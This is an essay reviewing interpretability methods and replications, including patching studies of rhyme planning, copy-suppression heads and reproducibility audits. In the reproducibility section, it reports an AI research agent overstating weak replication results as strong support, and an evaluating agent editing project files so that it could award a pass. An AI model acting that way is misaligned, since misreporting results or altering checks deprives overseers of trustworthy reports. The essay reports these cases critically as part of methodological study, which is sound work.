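In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two explanations of what the heads do. The first, which they attribute to Ortu and colleagues, is that the heads suppress words the model considers untrue. The second is that they suppress copying in general. Under the first, the heads should not suppress true answers. Under the second, strengthening the heads after "iPhone was developed by Apple" should make the model less likely to answer "Apple". They found that the heads also suppressed true answers when the prompt stated them,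 which supports the second explanation, and that the effects depended on the topic, particularly in the larger model.

Calling the heads "factual" would work for the original prompts only because copying was always wrong there. "Copy suppression" describes what the heads do in both tasks, so it is a better account than "factual head" or "negative name mover". The wider test confirmed the original observation that the heads lower the logit of the word they attend to, but changed the label.

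Campregher and colleagues also reproduced most of the original results and found that strengthening the heads still increased true answers with a different sentence structure. Both reproduction teams were at the University of Amsterdam and shared an author, so they are not entirely independent.

### Rhymes and the line break

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They used separately trained networks to break the model's activations into more interpretable features, and reported evidence that it plans the second line's rhyme at the line break, before writing any of that line.

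In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activations at each position. In the largest model of each family, the probes worked much better at the line break than at later positions, and this advantage tended to grow with model size. From this evidence alone, a researcher could easily conclude that large models generally plan at the line break.

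Patching gave a different answer. The team took pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and copied activations from the second into the first, either at the last word or at the line break. They then counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". These are results for some of the models when they patched all layers together, with 100 completions from five prompt pairs:

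| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to patching at the line break. In the other 13 models the rate was between 0% and 7%, which Ma and Rui treat as noise. Adding an average difference between rhyme schemes, instead of copying one activation, showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

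The negative result for Qwen3-32B is much more informative than the one for Qwen3-0.6B. In Qwen3-0.6B, even patching the last word almost never changed the rhyme, so the experiment probably could not have detected a plan at the line break. In Qwen3-32B, the same patch worked 76% of the time. The Qwen3-32B result still doesn't show that the line break plays no part. Patching the line break left the last word intact, so a model that uses both could have followed the last word when the two disagreed.

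Gemma-3-27B provides better evidence that the location where the information is used really changes. Patching the last word of the first line had a strong effect in early layers but a much weaker one from about layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. If later layers no longer depend on that word and the second line still rhymes, those layers must be getting the information from somewhere else. Ma and Rui accept, however, that the line break may matter only when a patch inserts something there.

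They also traced how the information gets to the line break. Replacing any one head's output there had no measurable effect, and neither did replacing the outputs of the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word. Replacing the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time, compared with 63% for the whole residual stream at the best single layer. Changing only what these five heads read from the last word changed the rhyme 57% of the time. An ordinary sweep over single heads would therefore have missed these heads, even though together they produce most of the effect.

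These results count against reading Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku as a description of language models in general. They don't contradict the account itself, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was not among the models tested. Size alone can't explain the difference between models, because Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B and did not show the effect. The way Gemma divides text into tokens can't explain it either, because the smaller Gemma models did not show the effect. Ma and Rui leave the cause open. They tested only five prompt pairs, so they also can't say whether the same heads handle other rhymes. At the best layer, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

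The measure also counts any word that rhymes with "fear". It can show that the activations at the line break carry information about the sound the next line should end with, but not that the model has already chosen the word.

### How often the work can be repeated

Dotsinski and colleagues could find the problem with the original dataset because Ortu and colleagues had published their data and code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested whether other interpretability projects allow this kind of checking. They used an AI agent to run the code, repeat the experiments and compare the results with the written claims. Ten of the 30 projects were published human work. A research agent produced the other 20, having been told to replicate known results in ten and investigate open questions in the other ten.

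Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the conclusions match the results. The most common consistency problem was a lack of error bars or statistical tests.

These figures don't mean that nine in ten findings are wrong. A project could fail a reproducibility check because some of its code crashed before a later version fixed it, or because it repeated a block of code unnecessarily. The scoring was also strict, since the agent evaluated each project three times and a single failure in any run counted. Suppose a flawless project faced eight checks in each run, and each check wrongly failed 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the project would have a 71% chance of at least one failure across the three runs (1 − 0.95²⁴).

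When the research agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit, its own circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating published findings from memory. If so, a replication by an AI agent may provide very little evidence unless someone checks the numbers, especially when the original result is famous.

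In another project, the agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third project reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had tested only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. Among the human projects, one repository lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments, and another contained a notebook that would not open. These problems prevent others from checking part of each published result, but they do not show that either result is false.

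The evaluating agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, and another 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements in each area. However, the three experts had co-written the paper, and each project had only one expert reviewer. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a project's files so that it could award a pass. Its tests of whether a finding generalised also sometimes checked little more than whether early layers in another model had a similar function.

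Rerunning the original code can catch missing files and wrong numbers, but it would not have exposed most of the limits described above. Rerunning the "Redefine" prompts on GPT-2 gives much the same answers, and the bias towards products named after their makers became visible only when someone sorted the prompts by topic. Positional retrieval looked unreliable only in longer lists.

Stander and colleagues disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues about small networks trained to multiply elements of a group (a mathematical structure, such as the rotations of a square). Repeating the original experiments might not have settled the dispute, because each experiment could have confirmed its own paper's account. A third study was needed to place the two accounts in a common framework.

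Re-examinations of published accounts can be hard to find. Lan and colleagues note that replications, small counterexamples and negative results often appear only in forum posts, chat servers or private messages, where later readers of the original paper are unlikely to see them.

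## From one patching result to a claim about mechanism

Researchers can look for many of these limits before they publish. Take the hypothetical head from earlier, which raises the logit difference from −3 to +0.6 on the usual IOI pair (the clean run scores +3). So far, the evidence supports only this sentence:

> On this pair, putting the head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores 60% of the logit difference.

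Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which generates hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which tests them. They recommend exploring with small prompt changes, which narrow down what each component tracks, and confirming with varied prompts. The plan below starts with small prompt changes and moves to more varied prompts. All the results for this head are invented.

### Seven steps for one head

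The head might carry the answer, the repeated name, or the position where that name first appeared. To find out which, the researcher runs the clean prompt, "Mary and John … John gave", and replaces the head's activation with its activation from each of several contrasting prompts.

| Source prompt | If the head carries the answer | If it carries the repeated name | If it carries the position | Result (from +3) |
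|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary … Mary gave" | Towards "John" | Towards "John" | No change | +2.9 |
| "John and Mary … John gave" | No change | No change | Towards "John" | +1.8 |
| "Anna and Tom … Anna gave" | Towards "Tom" | Weaker preference for "Mary" | Towards "John" | +1.8, "Tom" unchanged |

Only the position hypothesis fits all three results. (With two names, the position of the repeated name also gives away the position of the answer, so these prompts can't separate those two.)

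> In this sentence, the head carries the position of the repeated name and not its identity.

Someone who picked this head because it had the largest effect in a sweep should expect a smaller effect on new prompts. If the head restores 48% on average across 200 new pairs from the same template, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error is 1.4 points.

> For this template, the head's clean activation restores 48% of the effect on average (95% confidence interval 45% to 51%).

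The researcher next writes 20 new templates and repeats the contrasts in each one, using both name orders. Franco and colleagues found that one head can receive different signals for the two name orders, so measuring only the size of the effect would not be enough. Suppose the position result holds in 17 templates, and the three exceptions all end in a verb, as in "so John handed", instead of "to". The researcher noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so they need to check it on more templates of both kinds.

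> In 17 of 20 templates, including all those that end in "to", the head carries the position of the repeated name.

Noising the head on the original pair removed only 20% of the effect, so another part of the model can probably supply the same signal. For example, noising a second head alone might remove 15%, while noising both heads removes 70%.

> These two heads can partly substitute for each other, and the model keeps most of its preference without either one alone.

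Path patching can then show how the first head affects the output. The first head might act only through a later head, or it might act directly while the later head strengthens or weakens its signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching gives the same results in both cases, while path patching shows a direct connection only in the second.

A second metric could be the logit of each name separately. If the original patch raised the logit of "Mary" by 1.9 and lowered that of "John" by 1.7, general damage to the model would be an unlikely explanation. The number of correct answers would be a poor second metric here, because restoring 48% of the effect takes the logit difference from −3 to about −0.1, which still counts as a wrong answer.

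A more informative choice, which Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest, is the attention that name mover heads give to each name. Suppose the patch shifts their attention towards "Mary", and most of its effect on the answer disappears when the researcher holds that attention fixed.

> The position signal affects the answer mainly by changing which name later heads attend to.

**A prediction where rival algorithms disagree.** The head might instead signal where the *last-mentioned* name first appeared. In ordinary IOI sentences, the last-mentioned name is always the repeated one. The prompt "Mary and John went to the store. John was tired, so Anna gave a drink to" distinguishes the two algorithms because "John" is repeated but "Anna" comes last.

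The researcher takes the head's activation from prompts like this one and patches it into the corrupted run. If the head tracks repetition, the patch should work about as well as before, raising the logit difference by about 2.9. If it tracks the last-mentioned name, there is no earlier "Anna" to signal, so the patch can only remove the wrong signal, which might raise the logit difference by half as much, about 1.4. The researcher sets a cut-off of 2.2 before running anything, and the result is 2.7.

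> The head signals the position of a name that occurs twice, even when another name comes last.

A result of 1.5 would have led to a different sentence, about the last-mentioned name.

The researcher has no particular reason to expect head 8.6 in another model to do what head 8.6 does in GPT-2, so they repeat the contrasts on every head in the second model and test the best candidates on new prompts.

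> Both models contain heads that signal the position of a repeated name.

This sentence is about two models and one part of the task. A claim about how GPT-2 does the whole IOI task would need a confirmatory test of a complete circuit, preferably including prompts that the model gets wrong.

### Controls for the donor and the heads

Two controls in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) show what else a successful patch might have transferred. The models in this study see three-word sequences of arbitrary words that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and must complete a new sequence. Earlier work had found three groups of attention heads for this task. Abstraction heads turn words into variables, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern, and retrieval heads turn the resulting variable back into a word.

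Models do much better with ten examples than with one. Wessel therefore copied activations from a ten-example prompt (the donor) into a one-example prompt. In the matched condition, the donor used the same words. In the "shuffled-token" control, it followed the same rule but used entirely different words. The other control patched the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. These are the accuracies for the ABA pattern, on 200 prompts:

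| What is patched | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Symbolic induction heads, same words | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Symbolic induction heads, different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| Retrieval heads, same words | 67.0% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| All three groups, same words | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Random heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |

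A donor with different words can't supply the right answer, so any improvement must come from something more general, such as the rule. In Llama, using different words didn't change the improvement. In Gemma and Qwen, the improvement fell to 69% and 52% of its original size, so the heads in those models seem to carry some information about particular words as well.

Wessel reports this control only for the symbolic induction heads. The largest improvements, from patching all three groups, could therefore partly come from transferring the answer itself. Wessel disagrees, arguing that injecting the answer should have brought Gemma to the 99% it reaches with ten examples, not 87.5%. But an incomplete transfer of the answer would also fall short of 99%.

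A further test, in which the prompt contained no examples, is more convincing. When Wessel patched both the symbolic induction heads and the retrieval heads, the model tended to answer the same prompt with A if the donor was ABA and with B if it was ABB.

Patching random heads changed accuracy by up to 7.5 points in the table, so random heads are a better baseline for the circuit than no patch at all. Even so, the circuit can easily have a larger effect than random heads, since researchers select its heads for their large effects. Repeating the comparison with many random sets of heads would show how much the control varies.

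### A threshold fixed in advance

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) decided beforehand that success would require an effect in one condition and little or none in another. Their questions have an unstated constraint. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

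For each of 100 scenarios, they also wrote a version that states the constraint and one that removes it. They patched the residual stream from the last token of the explicit version into the other two. They then measured the change in the right answer's log probability relative to the tempting wrong one, in nats (natural-log units). The patch had to raise this relative log probability by more than 1.0 nat when the constraint applied, and change it by no more than 1.0 nat when it did not.

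| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +6.38 | −0.84 | Pass |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.07 | +0.03 | Fail |

The removed condition is a useful control because a patch that only transferred the finished answer "drive" would probably have had a large effect there too.

But the pass is less secure than it looks. A change of −0.84 nats divides the odds of the right answer by 2.3, which is too large to call "no effect". Li and colleagues chose the limit with a typical spread of about 3 nats in mind. If the changes vary that much between scenarios, the standard error is 0.3 and the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to −0.3, which extends past the limit of −1.0. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie within the limits. The fail also applies only to patching one layer at the last token, and Li and colleagues accept that patching several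 layers might succeed.

### How wide the claim should be

Heimersheim and Nanda take the cautious view that patching does not support any claim about behaviour outside the prompt distributions used. This view does not settle which prompts belong to the same distribution.

Franco and colleagues start from single prompts. Anthropic researchers did the same when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the answer on one prompt. This approach doesn't average results across prompts, so it can't obscure differences in mechanism between them. But a correct explanation of one prompt isn't enough to predict what the model will do on another, so researchers still have to compare prompts and find what they share.

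Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest defining a task by its mechanism, as the set of prompts that engage one circuit. The circuit then covers the whole task by definition, because any prompt that needs a different circuit is excluded. The claim becomes testable if one can say in advance which prompts qualify. For the invented head, one could test a claim about "templates that end in 'to'" but not one about "templates where the head matters".

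Bayat Makou and colleagues make claims about function that allow for many circuits. This view is best suited to unstable searches, but it needs a stricter test than average accuracy and offers little help to someone who wants to edit a particular component.

These positions are all compatible with the same data. Given the 17 successes and three exceptions, one researcher would describe each prompt separately, another would propose two tasks, and a third would ask whether the circuit found in one group gives the right answers on the other. The choice should probably depend on the claim's purpose. One prompt may be enough to explain a surprising answer, but to predict behaviour, someone must be able to tell from a prompt's wording which group it belongs to.

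### Extending a claim to other models

There are also several ways in which a finding might extend to another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five. For heads that signal a repeated name's position, they might look like this:

| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that do this |
| Position | The heads are about two thirds of the way through the layers |
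| Development | They form after a similar amount of training |
| Relations | They direct the heads that copy names to the output |
| Configuration | Their weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott regards shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as additional information. Wessel's results show that even function needs a precise definition. All three models have heads that carry a rule, but the patch worked equally well with different words only in Llama.

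To try two of the axes, Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine random seeds for each size. The heads formed at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, for instance, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

The development curves of different-sized models had an average correlation of 0.95, but any two curves that start low and rise once around the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also identified the heads by their attention alone and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

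One objection is that interpretability should only describe each model separately, particularly if software can find circuits quickly. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to say how the models resemble one another. That seems right, but anyone who relies on a particular model should still test it.

### Reporting and auditing

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and small corrections, and turn recurring lessons into guidelines. For activation patching, their guideline is to use several prompt distributions and report how much the outcome varies. They also want software that records which experiments each claim depends on, so that readers learn when one of those experiments fails.

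In a forum comment, one researcher described testing the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations wherever the hypothesis implies that doing so shouldn't matter. The researcher reported that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference.

Such a platform needs many active users, which Lan and colleagues admit they don't yet have, and checking other people's work currently brings little prestige. They also expect exhaustive tests of frontier models to cost too much. They want guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor".

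Mahale proposes turning the method of the IOI study into a numerical rule. Researchers would declare the defensible analyses in advance, and the evidence would pass if a set share of them, such as 80%, led to the same statement, so no regulator would have to decide which analysis is correct. For IOI in GPT-2 small, agreement was 72.9% even for the vaguest kind of statement, which had only two possible versions.

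The rule has some weaknesses. Vaguer statements pass more easily, and a statement with only one possible version would always pass. The result also depends on which analyses are on the list. If 60 of 100 agree, adding 100 near-copies of the majority raises the share to 160 of 200, or 80%. Analyses can also agree because they share a mistake. Changes that answer a different question, such as swapping only the names to test a head that carries position, shouldn't count as disagreement.

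Compute also limits how much a project can check. Mahale's study needed 1,320 circuit searches on a very small model. The seven steps for one head take a few thousand patched runs plus a sweep of a second model, which is manageable at that size. Most projects could at least run a dozen reasonable analyses and report the share that support their main claim, without treating 80% agreement as proof.

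Meeting a list of requirements does not guarantee that the tests were hard. A researcher could satisfy "use several templates" with 20 templates that all end in "to", and never discover the exceptions to the claim. One easy safeguard is to have someone outside the team write some of the test prompts.
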